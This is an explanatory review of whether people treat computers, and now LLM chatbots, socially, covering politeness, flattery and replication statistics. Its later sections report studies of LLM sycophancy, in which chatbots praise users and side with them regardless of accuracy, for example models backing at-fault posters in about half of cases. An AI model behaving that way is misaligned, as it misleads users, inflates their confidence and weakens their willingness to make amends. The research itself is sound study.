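# Do People Treat Large Language Models Socially? The Classic Findings on Computers, Retested

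## The original claim and the experiments behind it

Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) is the thesis that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another. The name also refers to the research programme that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues began at Stanford University in the early 1990s. In a series of laboratory experiments, they reported that people are polite to computers, respond well to flattery from them, return their favours and stereotype them by whether their voices sound male or female, while denying that they do so. Researchers call behaviour towards a machine a social response when it follows a rule that people normally apply to other people.

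Those experiments used desktop computers with simple, pre-written output. People now hold long conversations with chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), and researchers still usually start from the Stanford work to explain how people behave in these conversations. Heppner (2024) observed that almost all research on conversational agents and social robots refers to it. Heyselaar (2023) called CASA the most important theoretical contribution to have shaped research on human-computer interaction, even in a paper titled *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Whether the old findings apply to LLMs depends on what the Stanford group claimed and what their experiments could show.

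### The recipe

In a 1992 talk at Stanford, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass described experienced computer users who judged machines by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) published the thesis under the same title. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) gathered thirty-five studies and extended the thesis to television and pictures. The title refers to their claim that media equal real life.

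The book presents the method as a recipe, though Reeves and Nass admitted that this was somewhat overstated. The researcher picks a social science finding about how people treat each other and replaces one of the people with a computer or a television, both in the statement of the finding and in the original procedure. A human tutor, for instance, becomes a computer tutor. The researcher then runs the experiment to see whether the finding still holds. If it does, designers and theorists can draw on everything psychologists already know about it.

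People give more credit to specialists than to generalists, and one experiment tested whether they do the same with televisions. Participants watched news stories and clips from comedy shows. Some watched everything on a set labeled as a news and entertainment television. Others watched the same segments, but with the news on a "news television" and the comedy on an "entertainment television". Viewers of the specialist sets rated the news as more informative and objective, and the comedy as more relaxing and enjoyable.

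In a review of *The Media Equation*, Dourish accepted the results but doubted that they supported the conclusion. He thought the experiment revealed more about American broadcasting than about how people respond to technology. Reeves and Nass had themselves wondered whether viewers were thinking of specialist networks rather than specialist sets, and a further experiment of theirs supported this idea. They concluded that the medium in question was the network and that the equation still held. Dourish replied that viewers who expect better news from one broadcaster than from another may simply know something about how broadcasters make and pay for news. The same problem applies to the recipe in general, because matching results from people and machines leave open whether the same process produced both.

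The group applied the recipe widely. Nass and Reeves (1997), in *Social and Natural Interfaces*, a tutorial for software designers, offered to cover 24 concepts from the social sciences. The main social responses that the programme reported are these:

- Politeness: people rate a computer more favourably when that computer asks for the rating than when another one does.
- Flattery: people like a computer better, and think it more helpful, when it praises them.
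- Reciprocity: people do more work for a computer that has helped them than for a different computer.
- Self-disclosure: a computer can draw intimate information out of people.
- Personality: people recognise a dominant or submissive style in a computer's wording and prefer the style closer to their own.
- Gender: people apply stereotypes about men and women to computers with male and female voices.
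- Team membership: people who expect to share an evaluation with a computer feel more similar to it and follow its suggestions more.
- Interpersonal distance: people attend more closely, and react more strongly, to a face that fills the screen, as they do to someone standing very near.

### Four claims in one

Reeves and Nass drew a very strong conclusion from these results: "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They also wrote that the rules of social life apply "equally well" to media. Those two sentences contain four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

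| Claim | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | People show social responses to machines | Behaviour towards a machine shifts when a social rule predicts that it should |
| Equivalence | These responses match responses to people | The same task with a machine partner and with a human one |
| Automaticity | The responses need no belief or intention | Evidence of what people believed, noticed or intended at the time |
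| Universality | The responses hold for everyone, whatever their experience | Samples that differ in age, culture and familiarity with the technology |

An office worker who types "thanks, that's great" to a chatbot has shown a social response, so occurrence holds for her, though other people may never thank a machine. If she would have thanked a colleague at greater length, equivalence fails. She might have typed it from habit, as a joke, or because she suspects that the program has feelings, and only habit would count in favour of automaticity.

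*The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) describes an earlier experiment on flattery by Johnson and colleagues. People with long experience of computers responded to a computer's praise much as people respond to human praise, but people with little experience did not. This supports the claim that social responses to computers occur and counts against the claim that they are universal. Most computer users in an informal survey had expected the opposite effect, with experience weakening social responses.

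Reeves and Nass based their claim that social responses to computers are automatic largely on participants' denials. Participants in the politeness study insisted that they would never change a rating to spare a computer's feelings, and Reeves and Nass concluded that the response must be unconscious. But a denial after the event is weak evidence of what went on in someone's head during it. Their evidence that the responses are universal was also weak. They wrote that the media equation held for every group they had tested, including children, business people and technology experts, but Dourish believed that the participants were largely Stanford students. Nass later listed "U.S. only" first among the media equation's deficiencies in his lecture slides, *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*.

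### Why the result was surprising, and why LLMs change the test

The original findings were striking largely because the computers did so little. The first politeness experiment used a NeXT workstation with a black-and-white monitor that displayed only text and buttons, with no pictures, icons or voice. Reeves and Nass added voices only in a later version. The gender experiment did need voices, because nothing else suggested a man or a woman. In the team experiment, a typical message described the flashlight as very important because it was the only reliable way to signal after dark. The message contained no "I" and no greeting. The computer's rankings came from a formula based on the participant's own rankings. If the participant ranked an item second, for example, the computer ranked it fifth.

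The participants were also unlikely to be confused about what a computer is. Reeves and Nass deliberately chose daily computer users for the politeness experiments, and many of them wrote programs themselves, so a sceptic could not put the results down to childishness, inexperience or impressive technology. That left a few social cues, meaning features that suggest a person, as the explanation, and the surprising part of the thesis was that so few were enough. Johnson and Gardner listed three that ordinary computers of the period had: they produced words, their responses depended on what the user had done before, and they filled roles that people usually fill, such as tutor.

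An LLM chatbot is a very different object. An LLM is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations and, usually, on human ratings. Raters score or compare its answers, and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The chatbot writes a new reply to each message, follows the conversation and commonly refers to itself as "I". It can apologise, joke and pay compliments. Its manner comes partly from what human raters liked, which was not true of the flashlight message.

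Courtesy toward an LLM is further evidence that people treat computers socially, but it cannot establish whether minimal cues are enough to produce this behavior, because a chatbot supplies almost every verbal cue at once. It is also harder to interpret than courtesy toward the NeXT tutor. Users could not have gained anything by being nice to the tutor, whereas an LLM's answer depends on how the request is phrased, so a user may be deliberately polite to get a better answer. Testing how few cues are enough requires removing cues from the chatbot or using simpler machines.

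### Two kinds of experiment

Most of the Stanford studies varied something about the machine or the situation and looked for a change in behaviour. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people a problem to solve with one of two computers. The "dominant" computer phrased its suggestions as assertions and commands, displayed high confidence and always went first. The "submissive" computer phrased the same information as questions and tentative suggestions, and always went second. People were more satisfied with the computer whose style matched their own personality. This cue-varying design is a good way to establish that a cue matters, but it cannot establish that the cue matters as much as it would coming from a person, because no participant worked with a person.

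The Stanford group often drew the stronger conclusion anyway. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, wrote that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with another human. All 56 of their participants worked with a computer, and they took the human comparison from other researchers' published studies. Johnson and Gardner objected that such computer studies differ from the original human studies in participants, setting and the way they create the effect, so the degree of equivalence "cannot be assessed". Testing equivalence requires a partner-comparison design, which uses the same task, procedure and measures for people who believe they are dealing with a machine and people who believe they are dealing with a person.

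Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) ran such a test in *Media Inequality in Conversation*. They asked 130 students to imagine that a plane crash had stranded them in the desert, and to discuss by text with a partner how to rank twelve salvaged items by their importance for survival. The partner's replies came from a script, which had a bossy version and a deferential one. Shechtman and Horowitz told some students that the partner was a computer program and others that it was a student in the next room, used both versions of the script with each group, and otherwise treated the groups alike. Students who thought their partner was human wrote longer comments, about 35 words against 28. They also made far more remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, commands, concessions and insults, averaging 11.9 against 2.8 for the supposed computer. When the script was bossy, students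 tried harder to influence a supposedly human partner in return, but the bossiness made no significant difference to how they treated the supposed computer.

These results are compatible with occurrence, since people did make some such remarks to a program, but they are hard to reconcile with equivalence. Other comparisons of this type have found smaller differences. Johnson and Gardner reviewed several and found that most showed a difference in the degree of the social response, not its kind. The exception they noted was an experiment by Jettmar and Nass on monitoring, in which people who were confident at a task did better when they thought a person was monitoring them and worse when they thought a computer was.

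Using live LLMs introduces a problem that the scripted studies avoided. If some participants chat with an LLM and others with a human, both the label and the words differ, and either could cause a difference between the groups. An experimenter can separate the two effects by varying what participants are told independently of who or what wrote the replies. Otherwise, the comparison measures the combined effect of the label and the words, which may be what a company wants to know but does little to explain why people respond as they do.

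### Reading the numbers

An invented example illustrates the statistics central to this debate. Forty people get help from a chatbot and rate it from 1 to 10. Twenty give their ratings to the chatbot itself, with an average of 7.5, and the other twenty answer on paper, with an average of 6.5. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2 points within each group.

The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, here 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some researchers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples. The confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.3 points. That range includes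 both zero and a difference of two points, so the experiment has not shown whether people were polite.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With twenty people in each group and a true d of 0.5, power is only about 34%. Raising it to the customary 80% would require 64 people in each group. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence against an effect. Small studies can also make a modest effect look larger than it is. When power is low, such an effect is likely to reach statistical significance only if the study overestimates it, and journals prefer to publish significant results.

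The early CASA experiments were small. The first politeness test had 22 participants, eleven to a group, which gives roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a medium effect. The team experiment had 56 participants, and its effect on feeling part of a team works out to a d of about 1, which is large. The true effect could be that large, but a single study of this size can't estimate it precisely.

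The remedy is to repeat the experiment. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure, machine or measure. When a conceptual replication fails, it is often hard to tell whether the idea is wrong or the new procedure is a poor test of it. Direct replication is difficult in this field because, even with the old machine and script, researchers cannot recruit participants who have never encountered a smartphone or a chatbot.

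Researchers in human-computer interaction seldom tried to replicate earlier results. Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues (2014), in *Is Once Enough?*, reviewed 891 papers that a leading conference and three journals published between 2008 and 2010. They found 28 that attempted to replicate an earlier result, or 3%. Counting only the 429 papers that reported suitable experiments raises the share to 6.5%. Only three of the 28 were strict repeats. Similar counts in psychology and marketing are around 1%, so the field was not unusually lax. Still, with so few replications, a striking result could circulate for years before anyone outside the original laboratory checked it.

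Most of the 28 replications reported only whether the earlier finding held up, and only two compared effect sizes with the earlier work. One paper described its result as consistent with a previous study. The two results were consistent in statistical significance, but Hornbæk and colleagues estimated the new effect at d = 0.13 and the old one at 0.79 or 1.58, depending on which of the earlier paper's statistics they used.

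## Politeness towards the machine being judged

People usually give a kinder opinion of someone when that person is the one asking. Reeves and Nass used the example of Ed Koch, the mayor of New York who liked to ask crowds "How am I doing?" They supposed that someone who told Koch he was doing well might be harsher with a newspaper pollster that evening. They also expected the answers to Koch to be more alike than the answers to the pollster, because people who are being polite tend to say the same thing, while their candid opinions differ.

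The same rule gives a simple test for computers. If people are polite to computers, they should give a computer higher and more uniform ratings when it asks about its own performance than when a second computer asks the same questions about it.

### The original experiment

The result first appeared in the 1994 paper that gave the research programme its name. Nass, Moon and Carney published a fuller report, *Are people polite to computers?*, in 1999. Participants sat down one at a time at a computer that taught them about American culture. It displayed twenty facts, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one the participant indicated how much they already knew about the subject. The experimenter had told them that the computer would choose facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same twenty in the same order. Chiasson (2004) explained in *The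 Effects of the Media Equation on Children* that this cover story was meant to make the students feel that they were taking part in an exchange and not just reading.

Participants then took a multiple-choice test of twelve questions. The computer told every participant that the same eight answers were right, and after each question it praised its own teaching. In the script that Heyselaar later reused, one comment ended "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well." The praise made clear which rating would be polite. The experimenters otherwise kept the program impersonal. It never used "I" or the participant's name, or mentioned feelings.

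Participants then rated how well adjectives such as "competent", "fair" and "warm" described the session. One group typed their ratings into the computer that had taught them, another used an identical computer, and a third answered on paper.

Published accounts of the experiment differ. Reeves and Nass described 22 people in two groups, with the other computer across the room and the paper questionnaire used in a follow-up experiment. The 1999 report describes 30 people, 10 for each way of answering. Chiasson's summary of that report places the other computer in the next room. In both accounts, the comparison between the two computers involved about 20 people.

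According to Heyselaar's summary of the original data, people who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who answered on another computer gave the teaching computer 4.5. Because people within each group gave similar overall scores, this 1.1-point gap amounts to an effect size of about 1.5, three times the conventional "medium".

Ratings were also more uniform among people who answered on the computer that had taught them, as the politeness rule predicts. The standard deviation of their answers averaged 2.0 across the 21 adjectives, compared with 2.5 for people who answered on the other computer. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated each adjective as a separate piece of evidence, even though the same few people had rated all of them. One erratic participant could widen the spread on many adjectives at once.

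Reeves and Nass considered several other explanations for the gap. No participant guessed that the study concerned politeness or that the number of computers mattered, so they were probably not trying to produce the expected result. The position of the second computer could not explain the gap either, because ratings on paper were lower too. Participants might have been polite to the programmer, but none reported thinking about one. Those who used two computers also assumed that a single programmer had written the software for both, so politeness to that person would have raised the ratings on both machines and left no gap.

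Persuasion could also explain the ratings. Only the people who stayed at the first computer gave their ratings on the screen that had just displayed its self-praise. If that praise persuaded people, and its effect faded when they moved to another computer or to paper, the ratings would show the same pattern even if no one was being polite.

Nass, Moon and Carney repeated the experiment with thirty more people and computers that spoke. People again rated the computer more highly when it asked about itself. Reeves and Nass noted that voices produced no more politeness than plain text. However, groups of ten are far too small to show that two effects are equal.

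### What ten people per group can show

With ten people in each group, a difference reaches statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold only if the observed effect size, d, is at least 0.94, which is very large. The test statistic, t, must exceed 2.10, and it equals d divided by 0.447, which is √(1/10 + 1/10).

The power to detect a true effect of 0.5 is only about 18%. The 95% confidence interval around the original d of 1.5 runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a medium effect to a very large one.

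### The repeat thirty years later

Heyselaar published what she described as the first direct replication almost three decades after the original experiment. In 2022 she recruited 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, about three-quarters of them women, with an average age of just under 23. She reused the experimenter's script, the facts about American culture and the computer's praise of itself from the original. Seventy-four people rated the computer on the machine that had taught them, and 58 rated it on an identical machine in the room next door.

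Both groups gave the machine an average rating of 5.7. The effect size was −0.03, a negligible difference in the direction opposite to politeness. Answers given on the computer that had taught the participants were also no more uniform than those given on the computer next door, with average standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.1 respectively.

Unlike the original, this experiment was large enough to give a fairly precise estimate. The standard error of d is about √(1/74 + 1/58), or 0.175, so the 95% interval around −0.03 runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.31. That rules out the original effect of 1.5 and a medium effect of 0.5, but not a small one. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and the customary 80% chance of detecting it would require almost 400 people in each group.

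Heyselaar concluded that the effect had faded as desktop computers lost their novelty. Her data fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with an effect that was always small. If the true effect in the 1990s had been 0.31, the top of her interval, an experiment with ten people per group would have produced a significant result only about one time in ten. The original finding would then have required some luck, but not an implausible amount. One small experiment from the 1990s and one larger one from 2022 are not enough to establish whether or when people changed.

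The repeat also differed from the original in ways that might matter. Heyselaar could not obtain the original model of computer, so she used modern Dell desktops. Her participants rated the adjectives on a nine-point scale, whereas the original scale had ten points, according to Chiasson. Facts about American teenagers may have meant less to students in the Netherlands than to students at Stanford. None of these differences seems likely to remove politeness altogether.

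Heyselaar herself raised a more serious possibility. People now take for granted that computers are connected, so her participants may have assumed that the first computer had access to the ratings they typed on the one next door, and been polite on both. The averages partly fit this idea, because both of her groups scored close to the polite group in the original experiment (5.6) and well above the candid one (4.5). But the Dutch participants may have had a higher opinion of the tutoring, and scores from such different samples are a poor basis for comparison.

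A paper questionnaire would have helped to settle the matter, since the first computer plainly could not receive answers written on paper. Heyselaar left that condition out because, as the original report had acknowledged, people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. Omitting it made the comparison between the two computers cleaner.

### Phones, handhelds and robots

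FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to replicate the 1999 report, Leichtmann and Nitsch's (2020) conceptual replication with a robot, and records it as a failure. The entry omits Heyselaar's experiment, which was much closer to the original.

Leichtmann and Nitsch had 107 students at a German military university talk for about 90 seconds with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an operator controlled from another room. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours. Afterwards Pepper, a different humanoid robot or a tablet asked the students how likeable Pepper was and how good the conversation had been, and they answered aloud. If the students were being polite, Pepper should have received its best ratings when it asked the questions itself. None of the four comparisons showed a significant difference.

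This was a weak test of politeness. The students had little to be tactful about, since they rated the quality of the conversation above 4 out of 5 whichever device asked. Pepper also called itself "robot 1" during the evaluation, and the test would have been stronger if it had asked "How much do you like me?" The experiment was also too small to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology, which the researchers calculated would take 222 people.

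Their questionnaire bears on the old objection about programmers, because at least some of the students had a human audience in mind. On a five-point scale, the students' average agreement that they had thought about the human behind the machine was 3.3, and answers varied widely. No one in the Stanford experiments had reported thinking about the programmer.

Four other experiments used a similar design. Carolus and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate a smartphone on that phone, on another phone from the laboratory, or on their own. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website. Hoffmann and colleagues used MAX, a life-sized virtual character, and compared the ratings MAX collected with ratings on paper. Chiasson had adults and children take a lesson about animals on a desktop or handheld computer and then rate it on the same device or on paper.

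| Experiment | People | Who or what asked for the ratings | Difference (d; positive means politer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolus and colleagues | 108 | Same phone or another laboratory phone | No significant difference (p = 0.82) |
| | | Same phone or participant's own phone | 0.57 (0.10 to 1.04) |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | 72 | Same or different computer | No significant difference |
| | | Same or different website | 0.49 (0.02 to 0.96) |
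| Hoffmann and colleagues | 63 | MAX or paper in the same room | 0.66 for competence; no significant difference on three other scales |
| Chiasson, adults | about 35 | Same computer or paper | About 0.4 for opinion of the computer; not significant |
| Chiasson, children | about 35 | Same computer or paper | About 1.1 for opinion of the computer |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | 107 | Pepper or another robot | 0.41 for likeability (−0.07 to 0.88) |
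| | | Pepper or a tablet | −0.06 for likeability (−0.54 to 0.41) |

Reviewers can disagree about which of these experiments reproduced the effect. Heyselaar counted the smartphone and website experiments as successes, but neither found a difference between ratings given on the phone or computer being judged and ratings given on an equivalent device. The same comparison showed no significant difference with robots or in Heyselaar's own study.

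The differences that did appear came from comparisons that changed more than the machine people answered on. Carolus and colleagues expected people to feel closer to their own phone and therefore answer more honestly on it. But someone who rates an unfamiliar phone while holding their own is also holding a rival product.

Chiasson's result for children is harder to dismiss. Children who answered on a screen were significantly more positive about the computer than those who answered on paper, but their ratings of themselves, the tutorial and the scoring differed little. Politeness would produce this pattern, whereas a general tendency to be more generous on a screen would raise the other ratings too. The difference in ratings of the computer had a p-value of about 0.003, so it would be significant even after a correction for the ten comparisons Chiasson made across adults and children. The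 adults' ratings differed in the same direction, but there were too few adults to tell a moderate effect from none. Neither age group was more polite to handheld computers than to desktops.

The website result suggests that people may direct their politeness at something other than the physical machine. Early experiments with voices point the same way. In Chiasson's summary, participants rated a tutorial more favourably when the voice that had taught them also asked for the evaluation than when a second voice on the same computer asked. When a voice praised the tutorial, it made no difference whether the voice came from the original computer or another one. People treated each voice as a separate speaker, whichever computer it came from. If that is right, people may never have seen a second desktop with the same software and no voice as someone different from the first, especially if they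 are used to reaching the same services from any device.

Product testers can guard against polite answers before the theoretical question is settled. Reeves and Nass advised them to collect opinions on paper or on a different computer, or to have people compare two products, which distracts them from being polite. Leichtmann and Nitsch still recommended a separate device where accuracy is important, despite their null result. The precaution takes little effort, and it also applies to a chatbot that asks users to rate its answers.

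### Courtesy towards chatbots

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with an LLM. Researchers have instead measured how politely people write to chatbots.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people used LLMs to plan trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill. The participants did not know which model they were using. A separate LLM classified the tone of each person's writing as polite, neutral or impolite, and its labels almost always matched those of human checkers in a sample. About 95.2% of the conversations were neutral, 4.7% (100 conversations) were polite and 0.1% (three conversations) were impolite.

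Courtesy was therefore rare, at least among participants carrying out assigned tasks for a study. People who chat with an LLM for company or advice may write differently. The study classified messages by tone, so its results do not show how many contained "please" or "thank you". Wang and colleagues suggested that people may see the assistant as a tool and care more about being clear and efficient than polite, but they did not report asking participants why they wrote as they did.

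The researchers also had LLMs play the part of users, and these simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations. The real participants were seldom polite, so studying courtesy through simulated conversations would overstate how polite people are to chatbots. The real participants also seldom showed appreciation, and in almost three-quarters of their conversations they gave no feedback on the answers.

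The figure of 4.7% does not show that Nass's finding failed to replicate, because he measured a different kind of politeness. His participants gave a better opinion of a computer when that computer asked for it than others gave when asked elsewhere, presumably at the expense of accuracy. Saying "please" does not require a user to misstate an opinion, and it does not show whether they would soften a criticism. Someone might thank a chatbot and then give it one star, while a user who types only curt commands might rate it generously because the chatbot itself asked for the rating.

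Courteous wording is also easier to choose deliberately. People may write "please" because they hope for a better answer or want to stay in practice for dealing with people. The Stanford participants, by contrast, denied having been polite, and their politeness showed only when ratings were compared between groups.

Neutral wording also does not show that people treat an LLM differently from a person. Colleagues often leave out "please" too when they message each other about a shared task. Testing whether people are less courteous to a chatbot would require messages to human assistants about the same tasks, which Wang and colleagues did not collect. Courtesy to machines is also not new; callers were saying "please" and "thank you" to automated telephone systems by the early 2000s.

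To repeat the experiment properly with an LLM, researchers would have to decide what counts as a different machine. A second laptop would not be enough, because the same chatbot is available on both. Users might see a new conversation with the same chatbot as the same partner or a new one, depending on whether they think it remembers them. A chatbot with another name from another company would be more clearly different. Even then, users might assume that the first company would see their ratings, so the experiment would also need a questionnaire from an independent organisation, on paper if possible.

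The chatbot's answers would have to be equally good in every group, and some would have to be mediocre, since people have no need for tact when they are satisfied. The samples would also have to be large, because Heyselaar's result means we should expect at most a small effect from a plain desktop computer. An LLM might produce a larger one because its replies are fluent and personal, but an experimenter would still need nearly 400 people for each way of asking to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

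## Flattery, returned favours and self-disclosure

In the politeness experiments, the computer asked people for an opinion of its own work. In other Stanford experiments, the computer first complimented people, gave them useful help or told them a fact about itself. If people apply social rules to computers, they should like a computer more when it flatters them, help one that has helped them and confide in one that has told them about itself.

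Each of these responses could also have a non-social cause. Kind words may lift people's mood whatever their source, people may think a tool that has just worked well is worth more effort, and they may take a frank remark before a question as a sign of how frank their answer should be. LLMs complicate this further because their compliments often come with agreement, which people may reasonably take as evidence that they are right.

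### Praise unrelated to performance

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested flattery with 41 people and a guessing game. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed the animal, according to *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on how computers' messages affect users' moods and choices. The computer gave one group sincere praise, a second group flattery that they knew did not depend on anything they did, and a third group generic feedback.

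People who knew the praise was empty still reported a better mood than the generic-feedback group, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Sincere praise had similar effects. If people had valued the praise as information about their performance, sincere praise should have worked better.

With only about 14 people per group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderately larger effect from sincere praise than from flattery. Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person, but as in the team experiment, no participant worked with a person, so the experiment didn't test this comparison.

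Mood could account for much of the result. Someone in a good mood may rate everything more generously, including a machine that they do not regard as a social partner. The experiments in the Japanese paper offer some support for this explanation. Seventy-two people played a quiz and 60 played an animal-guessing game with a computer that flattered, criticised or stayed neutral. Flattery made the players calmer and more relaxed, but they did not rate the flattering computer especially highly. They were also no more willing to accept the computer's suggestion that an answer might be wrong, or to help when it asked them to update its database. Between people, flattery tends to make requests more successful, except when the flatterer obviously wants something. With 20 to 24 people per group, these null results are weak evidence, but they suggest that flattery from a computer may affect people's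 mood more than their behaviour.

People also read intentions into each other's praise. Praise for an easy success can imply that the speaker expected little, while criticism can imply that the speaker thought the person capable of more. Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, repeated a 1986 experiment on this paradox with computers in place of the human evaluators. Participants responded to the computer's praise and blame but took both at face value, whereas people had guessed at the motives of human evaluators. Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise*, found something closer to the human pattern. People who received criticism as text reported more motivation and a higher opinion of their own ability, and thought the computer more intelligent. The two results conflict on whether people look for a motive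 behind a computer's feedback, and neither suggests that the response to praise is a fixed reflex.

Experience with computers may matter too. Johnson and Gardner reported that the experienced users who responded to flattery in their 2004 experiment with Wiles also tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth. Their better mood and higher opinion of the computer may therefore have come from feedback they thought was accurate, rather than from flattery as such. Johnson and Gardner preferred another explanation, that long practice makes using a computer so routine that people stop paying attention to what it is, but they acknowledged that there was very little evidence of any link with experience. A more human voice does not seem to strengthen the effect of flattery, since recorded speech did not do so in Lee's *The more humanlike, the better* (2010).

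### Compliments and agreement from an LLM

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of accuracy. The 1990s computer could only flatter, but an LLM can do both in one reply, by praising a user's reasoning and then arguing for the user's conclusion.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated the two. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. One version then argued only for the participant's side, while the other kept presenting both sides. Each version came in a warm style full of praise and in a neutral, professional style. Conversations averaged about six minutes.

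Participants were less resistant to a chatbot that agreed with them. Their irritation and fault-finding averaged 2.09 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 for a balanced chatbot (d ≈ 0.4). Compliments increased their sense of dealing with someone sociable from 3.56 to 4.10. When the chatbot paid compliments, participants found it less authentic if it agreed with them (3.55) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). Without compliments, they found it more authentic if it agreed (4.09 against 3.71).

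In written comments afterwards, 26 participants who had used the flattering, agreeing chatbot expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a human "yes man". A man whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone thought it had done so because "I was making good points", although its instructions would have made it agree just as readily with the opposite view.

The evidence for the reversal is suggestive but thin. The interaction between tone and agreement was only just significant (p = 0.033), and the printed standard errors imply that neither gap would be significant alone. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The claim that trust followed the same pattern rests on a statistical model in which the effect on trust comes through perceived authenticity. Participants rated authenticity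 and trust after the same conversation, so the model cannot establish which influenced the other.

This experiment resembles the guessing-game experiment but does not repeat it. No one told the participants that the compliments were automatic, and the compliments were about opinions they had just expressed. The closest comparison is between the two chatbots that stayed balanced, because there the praise came without agreement, but those two differed in formality as well as praise.

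### Advice that takes the user's side

Agreement matters more when the user wants to know whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often eleven LLMs take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

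Three experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or, like the Reddit users, disapproved. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat.

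The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
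| Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The intervals for the live chat imply a d of roughly 0.6 for belief in having been right and 0.3 for the other two measures. Effects were larger when the quarrel was imaginary, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own conflicts. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

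These experiments were large and well powered, but they had no neutral group. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title). The results therefore cannot show how much approval raised people's confidence and how much disapproval lowered it. Part of the difference in people's willingness to return may also come from reluctance to go back to an adviser that had criticised them. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval.

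People could have become surer of themselves without following any social rule, because a reply that takes someone's side looks like evidence that they were right. Suppose an adviser says "you were right" to 90% of people who behaved well and 10% of those who behaved badly. Someone who starts with an even chance of having been right should be 90% confident after hearing this. If the adviser instead says it to 51% of those who behaved badly, as the models did on average, confidence should rise only to about 64% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51)). A user who does not know how readily the adviser agrees will end up too confident just by treating the reply as ordinary evidence.

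Several details of the experiments fit this explanation. A warm tone did not significantly change how people judged their own behaviour, although it should have if the reply had worked as a friendly gesture. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants also seem to have been poor at spotting bias. Cheng and colleagues found that participants mentioned objectivity in their written comments about equally often whether the chatbot had approved or disapproved.

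Of the three experiments, the one that varied the stated author comes closest to testing equivalence. Participants who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more, rated its quality higher and were more willing to return. But the stated author did not significantly change the reply's effect on their belief that they had been right or on their willingness to make amends. Cheng and colleagues inferred that knowing a reply comes from an AI system does not protect people from its influence. That seems right for large effects, but with about 200 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a half-point difference. Even an equal effect would not show that people treated the AI system as a person, since the same argument can persuade readers whoever they think wrote it.

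None of this repeats the original flattery experiment, in which people knew that the praise was empty. A closer test would compare two versions of a chatbot that give the same answers, one with compliments and one without. Users would be told beforehand that the compliments are added at random. If they still preferred the flattering version, it could not be because the praise was informative, although it could be because the praise improved their mood.

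### Returning a favour

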